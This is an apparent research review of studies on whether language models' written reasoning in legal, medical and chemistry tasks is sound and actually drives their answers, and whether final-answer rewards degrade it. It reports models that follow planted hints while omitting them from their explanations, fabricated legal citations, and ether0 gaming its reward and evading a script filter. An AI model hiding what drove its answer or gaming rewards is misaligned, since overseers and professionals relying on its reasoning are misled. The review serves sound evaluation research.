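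The researchers used 21 questions from 2021 to 2023, three in each of seven compulsory subjects. Every model answered each question three times, once with no help, once with sample questions and answers, and once with both the samples and the relevant statutes. Seven experts from a Japanese law faculty marked the resulting 189 essays. They judged whether each essay identified the issues, analysed the law, applied it to the facts and presented the argument clearly.

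The average mark was 25.6 out of 100, just above the 25 a real candidate needs to avoid failing outright. The experts graded 162 essays "poor", 17 "adequate", ten "good" and none "excellent". Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, 37.1, when given the statutes. Each expert marked only one subject, so a low average in a subject may reflect either weak essays or a strict marker. The newest of the three models dates from April 2025, so the marks are a poor guide to what later models can do.

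The experts left optional comments on 104 essays, and in 33 of these (32%) they criticised weak application of the law to the facts. They made this criticism of 13 of the 36 commented essays written without help and ten of the 36 written with the statutes, a difference small enough to be chance. A model can evidently be given the right statutes and still fail to apply them to the case. Supplying the statutes helped more with citation, with comments about missing or incorrect statutes falling from 11 of 32 essays with samples alone to six of 36 with the statutes added.

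Seven comments on o3's answers concerned invented laws or precedents. This number greatly understates the problem. In a separate check, a law school graduate went through every mention of a law or precedent in the 189 essays. A mention counted as false if its name or number did not correspond to a real source, or if the essay misrepresented the content it quoted. These are the totals for each model's 63 essays:

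| Model | Average mark | Laws and precedents mentioned | False mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.9 | 1,807 | 539 (30%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.9 | 801 | 92 (11%) |
| GPT-4o | 16.9 | 408 | 45 (11%) |

The average o3 essay contained more than eight false mentions. o3 had nearly six times as many false mentions as Claude 3 Opus, but both received the same average mark, so a reader could not have inferred the difference from the marks. The experts' comments were optional, and some experts may have lowered a mark without explaining why. Of the mentions of precedents, 67% were false, compared with 15% of the mentions of laws.

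The experts marked finished essays, not reasoning traces. In this kind of examination the answer is itself an argument, so the marks reflect how sound the written reasoning is. But each essay's single mark covers both its argument and its conclusion, so the marks don't show how often a correct conclusion rested on a bad argument.

### Right conclusions from faulty premises

In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025), Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues gave five general models 175 multiple-choice questions on United States civil procedure. The questions came from a textbook that includes expert explanations of the answers. The prompt included the relevant legal rules, so the models did not have to recall them.

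Four students, rather than lawyers, labelled 120 of the step-by-step answers, 30 from each of four models. They used the expert explanations as a guide and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each answer. They treated each step before the conclusion as a premise, and marked it as faulty if it misinterpreted the law or the situation, was irrelevant, or stated something false about the case. They labelled the conclusion separately, with one label for a correct conclusion drawn from a false premise.

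Between 27% and 31% of the right answers contained an error or an important gap. The paper gives two slightly different sets of totals, with 13 flawed answers out of 48 in one and 15 out of 49 in the other. Of the 131 premise errors, 115 were misinterpretations and only eight were false statements about the case. The models rarely invented material when the rules were in the prompt but often misread what they were given.

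Mishra and colleagues used GPT-4o to evaluate all the answers automatically. By its labels, GPT-4o chose the right option in 73.7% of its own answers, but only 44.5% of its answers were error-free. About 40% of its right answers therefore contained at least one labelled error.

That 40% is probably too high. Among the 120 answers the students labelled, the evaluator found errors in four of the 16 GPT-4-turbo answers that the students had marked error-free. None of the 120 came from GPT-4o, so the comparison didn't test how well the evaluator judged its own model's reasoning.

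An evaluator's label can be debatable, as in one case about domicile. In US law, a person is domiciled where she lives with the intent to remain indefinitely. Marla has moved to Denver for a two-year training programme and has no definite plans to leave. One model described her intent as "somewhat ambiguous" but correctly concluded that she was domiciled in Colorado. The evaluator called the description a misinterpretation, because open-ended plans count as an intent to remain. But Mishra and colleagues also call Marla's plans ambiguous when they introduce the case. A lawyer might want a more precise word and still accept the argument.

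The result looks better when counted by steps, since the evaluator found no error in 78% of GPT-4o's premises. But according to Mishra and colleagues, much of the text only repeats the legal context, and most errors occur in the smaller part where the model draws new inferences. A lawyer with little time should check those inferences first.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the models often reach right answers through superficial patterns learned in training. Their labels don't establish this, because a model may also reach a right answer despite stating a false premise, if the rest of its argument doesn't need that premise.

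### What DeepSeek-R1's traces contain

Yu, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined what a reasoning model writes before it answers, which the studies of essays and prompted answers did not cover. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning*, they tested nine general models on 17 Chinese and English legal tasks, then examined the traces behind DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers. They sampled 30 errors from each of several Chinese tasks and used all the errors from two English tasks. The paper does not describe the people who classified the errors.

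In sentencing cases, R1 sometimes chose the wrong crime and therefore the wrong range of penalties. In one trace, defendants had leased cars, forged documents and sold the cars. R1 considered both fraud and contract fraud and chose contract fraud, which Yu and colleagues classify as a confusion of crimes. Another trace proposed a sentence of 18 months "based on similar precedent cases" but named none in the printed passage, so a lawyer could not check them.

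Some errors came from outdated law, as in a trace about a gambling house. Reviewers need a reference date to call a provision outdated, because an older version may still govern an older offence. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by telling the models to apply the law in force on the date of the examination.

R1 also made up the content of citations. When asked whether *Lovern v. Edwards* supported a legal statement, R1 assumed in its trace what the case discusses, noted that the full case was not available, and answered yes because lawyers supposedly cite the case for that point. A lawyer who saw only the "yes" would not know that it rested on a guess.

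In 73% of 30 sampled errors R1 made when asked to recite an article of Chinese law by its number, it confused one article with another. In 17%, it fabricated the content. Confusion may be harder to spot than fabrication, because the text reads like real law and may well come from elsewhere in the statute.

All these examples come from wrong answers, so they cannot show how often the same faults occur in reasoning that leads to right ones. They also come from a general model, so they provide little evidence about the effect of rewarding correct legal answers.

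### Where the argument first fails

Chen and colleagues' system, LEGO, retrieves provisions of the Chinese Civil Code and instructs a general model, Qwen3-8B, to argue from provision to facts to conclusion. It answered 293 of 723 judicial examination questions correctly. The researchers classified the other 430 answers by the earliest step after which the model could no longer reach the right answer.

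- In 158 cases (37%), the model first went wrong by choosing an unsuitable provision.
- In 89 (21%), it applied a legal consequence before establishing a condition for it, for example by discussing breach before it had shown that a valid contract existed.
- In 42 (10%), it gave the wrong rule priority, such as a general rule over a special one.
- In 30 (7%), it overlooked an exception.
- In only 15 (3%), the first fatal error was in matching the facts to the elements of the rule.

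The last figure seems to conflict with the Japanese experts' frequent complaints about application, but much of the difference comes from how errors are classified. If a model chooses the wrong provision and then applies it badly, the answer is counted only under the first error. Failing to check a condition has its own category, although it is also partly a failure of application.

Better retrieval alone would not have fixed the model's choice of provision. When the researchers supplied the provisions cited in the official explanations, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.2%, a gain of five questions. The model therefore often had the right provision available and still reached the wrong answer. It helps reviewers to ask which rule governs before reading the application, since a careful application of the wrong rule can be very convincing.

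The study also included two models specially trained for law, LegalOne and DISC-LawLLM, but only to compare their accuracy. The classification of errors covers only LEGO.

### Unilaw-R1's judge and the missing lawyers

Unilaw-R1 is the only model in these studies whose developers describe reinforcement learning on legal questions. Cai and colleagues built it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, and used that same general model as the judge for the legal-validity part of the reward.

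This judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was weaker at law than the model it was judging. On the developers' own test of 800 legal examination questions, it scored 29.9%, while Unilaw-R1 scored 33.3% after fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning. The judge had the standard answer during training, which made it easier to tell whether a trace ended correctly. But to penalise the odometer argument, it would also have had to detect that the 90-day provision did not apply.

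Citations are similarly hard to judge. The criteria require article numbers and contents to match official texts, and a judge without the statute would have to check them from memory. In the recitation test by Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B, which is from the same family and has about ten times as many parameters, scored only 36 out of 100 for overlap with the official wording. A judge could therefore easily give validity points to a fluent but false citation.

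Cai and colleagues report that the model reached higher accuracy, and sooner, when trained with the validity score than when trained with accuracy and format scores alone. This is evidence that the score helped the model choose the right options, but it doesn't show that the model's arguments became sounder. The developers acknowledge that they did not analyse its step-by-step legal reasoning.

Without a lawyer's review of such traces, these studies cannot establish how often Unilaw-R1's correct answers rest on the wrong provision, or whether reinforcement learning made its arguments better or worse. The rates for general models cannot be used instead, because those models were trained differently and mostly faced different tasks. Cai and colleagues tested Unilaw-R1 before and after reinforcement learning, so the two versions that lawyers would need for a blind comparison exist.

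## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Lawyers comparing Unilaw-R1's arguments from before and after reinforcement learning could judge which were sounder, but not whether the model had relied on them to choose its answers. Testing for that reliance requires perturbation tests like those run on Chem-R. Several medical studies from 2026 used such tests, and some concluded that the visible reasoning largely doesn't affect the answer. That conclusion is broader than their results support, mainly because an answer can stay the same after a perturbation for good reasons as well as bad ones.

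The case of the 47-year-old man with aortic dissection can illustrate each kind of test. His findings included sudden severe chest pain, a diastolic murmur, weak pulses in both legs and a thickened left ventricle.

### Deleting a stated reason

Suppose a model cites the weak leg pulses as a reason for diagnosing dissection, and researchers delete the pulses from the question and ask again. If the model now diagnoses a heart attack, the pulses probably contributed to its first answer. If it still diagnoses dissection, it may never have used the pulses, or it may have used them together with the pain and the murmur, which are enough on their own for it to reach that diagnosis.

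*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general models from 2025, using 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each supported by an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time in the question and ran the model again. This removes the evidence for a step but leaves the model free to write new reasoning. On average, blacking out a quotation changed the answer only 10% to 12% of the time.

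Deletions reduced the number of correct answers for all three models. Afolabi and colleagues report that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this is misleading because they compare the percentage of wrong answers corrected with the percentage of right answers spoiled. ChatGPT-5 answered 92 questions correctly and eight incorrectly. On average, deletions spoiled 5% of its right answers and corrected 31% of its wrong ones, so it lost about 4.6 correct answers and gained about 2.5. Claude's rates imply that its accuracy fell by seven to eight points, which fits the eight points in the paper's appendix but not the one point in its main text. The drops for ChatGPT-5 and Gemini were small enough to be due to chance.

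The low share of changed answers is also hard to interpret. One question describes a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and microbe-filled vacuoles in his white blood cells. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. When the researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still mentioned several hospital stays for bacterial infections. Even without that sentence, the hair and the blood cells would still have pointed to the disease.

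The main objection to deletion tests is that they can miss the influence of redundant evidence, which matters most for well-supported answers. Suppose any two of three findings are enough to make a diagnosis. Deleting one at a time never changes the answer, so all three appear unused even if the model relied on all of them. Researchers could delete several at once, but five cited reasons can be deleted in 31 combinations, and a question without most of its findings may no longer make clinical sense. Afolabi and colleagues accept that single deletions give only a lower bound on a step's influence.

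### Accuracy, consistency and agreement

Hospitals can't run a deletion test on every answer, so a simpler sign of faithful reasoning would be useful. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, examined three candidates: whether the answer is correct, whether the model repeats it when asked again, and whether other models agree. They gave 150 MedQA questions to six models, two of them medical (MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B). Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers removed these from the question one at a time and calculated

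score = removals that changed the answer / concepts cited

The average score was 23.3%. It was lower for right answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). It also tended to be lower when a model answered more consistently (correlation −0.47). Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Bolla and colleagues conclude that accuracy, consistency and agreement are misleading signs of faithfulness.

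However, they report no control for answers that change between runs of the same question. In their repeated runs, the models gave the same answer about 88% of the time on average. If a model answers A in 88% of runs and B in 12%, two runs of the same question will differ 21% of the time (2 × 0.88 × 0.12). That figure is lower if the variation is concentrated in a few questions, but it can't fall below 12%. So if the deletion runs used the same random sampling, chance alone could account for at least half of the 23.3%, and possibly nearly all of it.

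Chance could also explain the other two patterns. If a model's answer to a question varies from run to run, it will change more often whatever the researchers delete, so inconsistent answers will score higher. Wrong answers will also score higher if models' answers vary more on questions they get wrong.

The paper's worked example shows why the control matters. GPT-4o-mini answered a question about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. One of the concepts it cited was DiGeorge syndrome, its own diagnosis. The researchers count this concept as a cause because the answer changed after they removed it, but the case as printed doesn't name the syndrome. Either they removed something else or the answer changed by chance.

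The low overlap between models may partly reflect wording, because even when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts overlapped by only about 3% to 14%. A model can repeat a right answer ten times for a reason its explanation omits, but these figures don't show that right or consistent answers come with less faithful reasoning than wrong or inconsistent ones.

### Corrupting a step

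Researchers can also edit the trace. In the dissection case, they might replace "the murmur suggests a leaking aortic valve" with "the murmur suggests a narrowed mitral valve" and let the model continue. If the answer changes, the wording of the trace can affect the answer. If it doesn't, the model may not have used the step, may have corrected the error, or may have worked out the diagnosis again from the question, which still contains all the findings.

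*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. Nine were general models and five had medical training, including HuatuoGPT-o1, whose developers used reinforcement learning on medical problems with checkable answers. The researchers cut traces short, deleted or reordered steps, changed numbers or inserted a neutral sentence, and then let the model continue to an answer. The median change in accuracy was about zero. HuatuoGPT-o1 was 1.2 points more accurate with damaged traces.

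Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the traces don't drive the answers, but accuracy can stay level while many individual answers change. Med42-8B, another medical model, was 0.6 points more accurate on average after the edits, but cutting its traces short changed 23% of its answers, compared with 5% for inserting a neutral sentence. So its traces had some influence, but the answers that improved roughly offset those that got worse.

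Most of the edits also barely changed the medical content. One was meant to replace a decisive detail but changed a randomly chosen number, which in traces with numbered steps could be the 1 in "Step 1". One of the inserted sentences was a reminder about the order of operations. A model could ignore such edits and still depend on a correct interpretation of the murmur.

*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) edited the reasoning of two medical models that answer questions about X-rays and scans, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B. GPT-4o-mini changed one clinical detail in the model's reasoning, such as the size of a lesion or the side of the body, and stated which answer the edited text implied. The researchers counted only cases in which that answer differed from the model's usual one, so each edit should have changed the model's answer.

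Such an edit may test deference rather than reasoning, because a model may accept any text it receives. To separate the two, Bhowal and colleagues supplied the same edited text in several ways. The table shows how often each model switched to the answer the text implied. Most questions required a yes or no.

| How the model received the edited reasoning | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence, with an instruction to trust it | 33.3% | 55.9% |
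| As evidence, without that instruction | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| As a senior radiologist's note | 24.2% | 46.1% |
| As a medical student's note | 24.0% | 42.5% |
| As "your own earlier finding" | 16.0% | 45.9% |
| In place of the reasoning it had just written | 73.5% | 61.6% |

Both models followed the edit most often when it replaced their own reasoning. If they had merely been deferring to authority, they should have followed the radiologist's note most often. Deference explains almost none of LLaVA-Med's behaviour but part of MedGemma's, because MedGemma followed the edit nine percentage points less often without the instruction to trust the text. The change in wording alone doesn't explain the effect, because paraphrases that kept the clinical content changed at most 3.3% of the answers.

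The traces were very short, though, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. In one case, LLaVA-Med wrote that "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, editing this sentence practically rewrites the answer, and the model only has to copy it. When LLaVA-Med was given edited traces in place of its own reasoning, it followed 86% of the edits that changed whether a finding was present, but only five of the 29 that changed the side of the body.

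The experiment therefore shows that a conclusion in the trace can determine the answer, but gives weaker evidence that the reasons for the conclusion matter. Li and colleagues found a similar difference in Chem-R, whose answers depended more on drafted structures than on statements about functional groups. Even when editing a trace changes the model's answer, that doesn't prove that the original trace produced the original answer.

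### Planting a hint

Suppose someone adds "Hint: the correct answer is heart attack" to the dissection case, and the model switches its diagnosis to heart attack. If its explanation mentions only the chest pain and the thickened ventricle, it has left out the reason for the switch. Redundancy doesn't weaken this result, because the researchers know what changed the answer. But the test covers only the hint's influence, and a model that follows hints may reason differently without one.

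Afolabi and colleagues appended a hint with a wrong answer to each of their 100 questions.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 51% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 0% |

ChatGPT-5 and Gemini changed most of their answers to match a hint but gave only medical reasons, which is the strongest evidence of unfaithful explanations in these medical studies. A physician who read those reasons wouldn't know that the models had followed a suggestion. Something similar could happen when a referral letter contains a mistaken diagnosis. Claude mentioned the hint more often, but it followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not it did so.

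The researchers asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, so the result applies to short explanations and not to any longer hidden reasoning. They also searched for phrases containing the word "hint", so they would have missed acknowledgements that were worded differently.

None of the three models mentioned the hint when it was correct. Much less can be inferred from this omission, because the models had already answered most of those questions correctly and the hint changed only 9% to 14% of their answers. The same is true of a test of answer order, in which Afolabi and colleagues gave examples whose correct answer was always option B. No explanation mentioned the order, but the models almost never chose B wrongly, so there was no influence to report.

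*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) therefore counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer. It tested 12 general reasoning models on 498 questions from academic and scientific exams, with six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in metadata. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, so the omissions by ChatGPT-5 and Gemini are not typical of every model.

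In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. He suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, although a final response may also omit it because it is shorter. Either way, a clinician who receives only the final explanation is much less likely to learn of the hint.

### Changing a fact in the question

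In another test, Xu and colleagues changed a detail about the patient, then checked whether the new trace mentioned the change and whether the answer was different. For their main result, they changed the patient's age or sex, negated a finding, or reversed a description of severity. Under their rule for age, the 47-year-old man would become 5, 12, 75 or 85. The table covers 10,615 edits and the 11 models whose traces they had, which excludes the three closed models.

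| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Trace doesn't mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues call the 72.9% figure the chain-decoupling rate and use it as their main measure of unfaithfulness. The rate for HuatuoGPT-o1 was 79.5%. Two of the 11 models wrote only about 21 words per trace, too few to mention much, and excluding them lowers the average to 68.5%. When a language model rather than a word search determined whether the trace used the new detail, the overall rate was similar, at 74.3%.

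#### What the clinicians' check leaves of the result

An unchanged answer is a fault only if the edit should have changed it. For example, changing the age of the man with dissection to 75 would not change his diagnosis. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and Xu and colleagues report that the original correct answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them. They call these edits destructive, meaning that they change the clinical evidence, but about a quarter of the sample were irrelevant additions, such as a sentence about a dental cleaning.

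The 98.5% also includes questions that one or both clinicians considered ambiguous. They agreed that the correct answer had clearly stayed the same in 60.4% of cases. One clinician judged 27% of the edited questions clinically invalid, and the other judged 6% invalid. Few edits clearly changed the correct answer, so a model that kept its answer usually had no clear reason to change it, and the unchanged answers provide almost no evidence of unfaithfulness.

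The other half of the measure is whether the trace omits the new detail. That happened in 89.5% of all cases, but a sound argument for dissection doesn't have to mention the patient's age. The rate is also calculated without checking whether the original trace mentioned the original detail. If the original trace never used the age of 47, it isn't surprising that the new one doesn't mention 75.

A trace that repeats the old fact is more serious. In one example, the question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, still discussed acute mountain sickness. That is a grounding error whether or not the correct drug changes, and a clinician could find it by comparing the trace with the question. The 72.9% figure doesn't separate such errors from harmless omissions.

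The 16.6% of cases in which the answer changed but the trace didn't mention the edit are harder to excuse. They make up 85% of all changed answers. Even here, the edited fact may not have been the cause, because irrelevant changes also affected the answers. In eight of the nine open-weight models without special training in reasoning, an added sentence about something like coffee or exercise changed 17% to 34% of answers. Reversing the severity changed 4% to 14%. (The comparison is rough, because only 14% of the questions contained a severity word to reverse.)

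Given the clinicians' check, the headline figure of 72.9% mostly reflects traces that leave out small changes that rarely affect the correct answer, so it isn't the share of traces that were unfaithful.

#### Edits that require another diagnosis

A more informative test would use changes that call for a different diagnosis. MamaBench, a collection of maternal and child health cases, has 217 pairs of related patients whose details support different diagnoses. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Moyondafoluwa and colleagues, 2026) used these pairs to test a 31-billion-parameter medical model. After reinforcement learning, the model diagnosed both patients correctly in 138 pairs, only one in 63 and neither in 16.

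In the 63 pairs where the model diagnosed only one patient correctly, an ordinary benchmark that included only that patient would have recorded a success. The pairs test whether the answer follows the evidence, but not whether the trace shows what determined the answer. To test that, a clinician would have to check whether each trace uses the finding that distinguishes the two patients.

### Answering without the reasoning

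If a model diagnoses the dissection correctly when told to answer without writing a trace, it doesn't need the trace to reach the diagnosis, but it might still use one when it writes it. Similarly, a physician who recognises a disease immediately may still work through the findings and change her mind if they don't fit.

Xu and colleagues compared the accuracy of nine models when they answered directly and when they reasoned first. The median difference was 0.4 points, in favour of direct answers. The questions were multiple-choice, so the models may have recognised many answers without much reasoning. Even when accuracy was similar, a model may have answered different questions correctly in the two conditions.

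The results for MamaReason depend on what counts as an answer. Adewuyi and colleagues allowed the model 3,000 tokens for reasoning and asked it to finish if it had not given a usable answer by then. The table shows the pairs in which both diagnoses were correct.

| Way of answering | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 113 of 217 (52.1%) | 116 (53.5%) |
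| After reasoning, without a request to finish | 95 (43.8%) | 98 (45.2%) |
| After reasoning, with a request to finish if necessary | 132 (60.8%) | 138 (63.6%) |

Reasoning seems harmful in the second row and helpful in the third. The model trained by reinforcement learning gave no usable answer on the first attempt in 94 of 434 cases, nearly always because it was still reasoning when it reached the limit. In 75 of these cases, the researchers found a diagnosis already in the trace, and when asked to finish, the model gave the same diagnosis in 67 of those 75. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from unfinished answers rather than wrong diagnoses.

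After reinforcement learning, and with the request to finish, the model got 22 more pairs correct when it reasoned than when it answered directly. This is some evidence that writing the reasoning improved the diagnoses, but it's not conclusive, because the model also had more tokens and sometimes a second request. It also doesn't show that the stated reasons were responsible, since a model may benefit from extra text whatever the text contains. The training reward also covered findings, urgency and treatment, so this isn't a test of a model rewarded only for its final answer.

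The agreement between trace and answer in the 67 cases could mean that the model copied its conclusion from the trace, or that it had reached the diagnosis earlier and stated it in both. Adewuyi and colleagues read the saved text here without altering it, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

In one case, the model wrote in its trace that it would go with juvenile idiopathic arthritis, but when asked to finish, it correctly diagnosed osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. A clinician who saw only the answer would count it as a success, without knowing that the last diagnosis in the trace was not the basis of the answer.

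### Unused reasons and false reasons

Xu and colleagues call a trace decorative if it doesn't drive the final answer. They distinguish this from an unfaithful trace, which also misdescribes how the model reached its answer. A decorative trace can still be medically correct, such as a textbook argument for dissection constructed after the model had already reached that answer. A physician can check the argument, but she can't assume the model would have answered differently without the murmur and the weak pulses.

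False reasoning can also change a model's answers. When Bhowal and colleagues supplied edited reasoning, which was often false, as evidence, MedGemma's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 71.8% to 47.6%. If a perturbation test shows that a trace influenced the answer, a physician still has to check whether the trace is true.

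## Whether final-answer rewards cause flawed reasoning

False reasoning can make a model's answers worse, as Bhowal and colleagues found when they gave it to MedGemma. Training that rewards right answers can therefore remove false reasoning when the model needs its reasoning to find the answer. But if the model can answer without that reasoning, the reward does little to correct the trace, and in one medical study unsupported claims nearly doubled while accuracy rose.

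### The argument

The case against final-answer rewards starts from two premises:

1. The reward depends only on the answer, apart from formatting.
2. For some questions, the model can reach the right answer without relying on what it writes in the trace.

Two models that give the same answers to those questions therefore earn the same reward, even if one produces sound traces and the other fabricates them. In that case, the reward does not favor sound traces during training.

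The argument that final-answer rewards cause flawed reasoning assumes that the reward checks only the final answer and that a model can answer correctly without sound reasoning. The first assumption is true by design for Chem-R and, for most of its training, ether0. It is false for TrustMed-RL and Unilaw-R1, whose rewards also cover evidence gathering or legal validity. Whether the second is true varies with the task. It is often true for Chem-R, since about 70% of its correct answers stayed correct when its trace was replaced with one about another molecule.

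Li and colleagues write the average reward of a model π as

J_ans(π) = E[r_ans(A, y)]

where A is the model's answer, y is the reference answer, and E is the average over questions and responses. The trace doesn't appear in the formula. Any two models that give each answer with the same probability therefore have the same J_ans, however much they fabricate. Li and colleagues limit the conclusion to cases where the model has a route from the question to the answer that bypasses the false statements.

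The formula leaves out GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the model. That penalty applies to the trace, but it pushes the model towards whatever the earlier copy tended to write, whether or not it was sound.

Four responses to the case of the man with aortic dissection illustrate a single training step. Their rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
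|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the pain, the murmur and the weak leg pulses | Dissection | 1 | +1 |
| Cites a chest X-ray that isn't in the case | Dissection | 1 | +1 |
| Cites true findings but leaves out the leg pulses | Heart attack | 0 | −1 |
| Cites true findings but leaves out the murmur | Pulmonary embolism | 0 | −1 |

Training increases the probability of the invented X-ray and the sound argument by the same amount. It also makes the true statements in the last two responses less probable, because those responses gave a wrong diagnosis.

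### Lucky guesses

A model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by guessing. Suppose it knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets a quarter of the other 60% right, so it scores 55%, and 27% of its right answers (15 of 55) are lucky guesses. A developer who keeps only traces with right answers will keep all the lucky guesses.

In reinforcement learning, if the model guesses eight times on one four-option question, about two guesses will be right, and the negative advantages of the six wrong guesses cancel out the positive advantages of those two. Training therefore doesn't reinforce a general habit of inventing arguments, on average, if such arguments are right no more often than the alternatives. But an argument usually favours a particular option. If the model invents a reason for option B, and B is right, training reinforces that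 reason along with the answer.

### From failing to remove flaws to creating them

The two premises support only the weak conclusion that final-answer rewards don't select against flaws that leave the answer unchanged. Critics often conclude that such rewards create flawed reasoning. That stronger conclusion requires a further premise, either that flawed reasoning earns more reward than the sound reasoning it replaces, or that training changes the traces in some other way and nothing prevents the change.

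ether0 provides an example of a flaw that did earn reward, though in its answers. When Narayanan and colleagues tried out various tests of whether a proposed molecule was reasonable, the model learned to insert peroxides to reach a required number of oxygen atoms, and hydrazines to make molecules more soluble. The developers had to add a stricter check on ring structures and groups of atoms. A false sentence in a trace usually has no such payoff. It could become more common, though, if it accompanied an easier way of getting the answer, such as recalling the answer from memory and adding a justification afterwards.

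### When sound reasoning earns more

The best objection is that final-answer rewards indirectly favour sound reasoning, as Wen and colleagues argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). If correct steps make a correct answer more likely, responses with correct steps will earn more reward on average, even though the checker evaluates only the final answer.

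A short calculation shows when this works. Suppose a share s of the responses to a question have sound reasoning, and these are right with probability a. The others are right with probability b. The mean reward is sa + (1 − s)b, so the sound responses beat the mean by

a − [sa + (1 − s)b] = (1 − s)(a − b)

This is positive whenever a is greater than b. The table gives the average advantage for large groups in which half the responses are sound.

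| Sound reasoning gives the right answer | Unsound reasoning gives the right answer | Average advantage, sound | Average advantage, unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | +0.61 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 95% | −0.17 | +0.17 |

The first row, where the objection holds, could describe a long calculation in which one false step usually ruins the result. In the second row, the model recognises the answer whatever it writes. The third row, where the strong conclusion holds, could arise when a model remembers the answer to an exam question but might be misled by the documents it finds.

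Even in the first row, the reward discourages unsound reasoning only because such reasoning leads to more wrong answers, so this effect weakens as wrong answers become rare.

The calculation also assumes that each trace is entirely sound or entirely flawed. Chem-R's traces contain both draft structures, which sometimes affect the answer, and statements about functional groups, which rarely do. A final-answer reward could therefore improve the drafts without correcting the false statements about functional groups.

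### Chem-R before and after reinforcement learning

Results from Chem-R's training fit that prediction. At successive stages, Li and colleagues measured what share of the functional groups named by the model were fabricated. The share was 34.7% in the general model Chem-R was built from, 22.1% after fine-tuning on chemistry traces, and 22.6% after reinforcement learning on final answers.

Most of the problem therefore existed before anyone applied a reward, which counts against the strong conclusion for this model. The evidence supports the weak conclusion much better, because more than a fifth of the claims were still fabricated after reinforcement learning. The rise of half a percentage point is too small to interpret without repeated training runs. These figures also come from a single series of models and cover only claims that software can check against a structure.

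Fine-tuning reduced fabrication by about a third, even though another model had written the example traces from known answers. But example traces can also introduce flaws. *OncoCoT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a collection of reasoning examples about cancer care, points out that developers of medical training data often keep a trace if its answer matches the key, although the reasoning may be incorrect. Like a final-answer reward, this filter can accept flawed reasoning that reaches the correct answer, and a model trained on such data can learn bad arguments before reinforcement learning starts.

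Yang and colleagues use case reports instead. A model reasons about a decision from the patient's history up to that point, then revises its reasoning to agree with what the doctors did and what happened next. The revision may correct medical errors, but the revised traces are written to reach a known result, as Chem-R's example traces are.

### The decline in ether0's traces

ether0's traces did get worse during reinforcement learning. As training progressed, Narayanan and colleagues saw made-up chemicals, Arabic and Cyrillic characters, text jumbled with brackets, and thoughts that had gone off the rails. They had GPT-4.1 grade the traces as "great", "alright" or "bad". After the first fine-tuning, nearly all were great. The grades then fell while separate versions of the model trained on different tasks, most of all in translating systematic chemical names into structures, changing a molecule's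 solubility, and retrosynthesis.

The grades don't measure whether the reasoning is sound, because the judge was instructed to look only at formatting, typing errors and relevance, and not to assess the accuracy of scientific claims. A trace in flawless English could be graded "great" despite false chemistry, or "bad" because of a few Arabic words in otherwise correct chemistry. The record shows that traces became harder to read and less relevant, which matters to a chemist reviewing them, but not whether their chemistry became less accurate.

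The developers then tested their filter for low-quality traces. They trained two models, each for all tasks, on responses from the specialised versions. One model was trained on the filtered responses and the other on the unfiltered ones. The two training sets were almost the same size because each problem usually had several responses, so a rejected one could be replaced. Both models then went through the same reinforcement learning.

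The filtered run produced slightly better traces, and its test accuracy was a few percentage points higher. People who read traces from both runs preferred those from the filtered run. This gives some support to Wen and colleagues' objection, since cleaner reasoning went with better answers. But the difference might have a simpler cause, such as imitating tidy text. In either case, training on the final-answer reward alone had not produced that improvement.

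After the judge removed traces with Arabic characters, the model started using Cyrillic ones in the next round of reinforcement learning, so it evidently wasn't just repeating what it had seen in the filtered examples. The developers added a second filter that searched for characters from a long list of scripts. Nothing suggests that Cyrillic helps with chemistry, so its use looks more like drift in a part of the response that the reward barely constrained.

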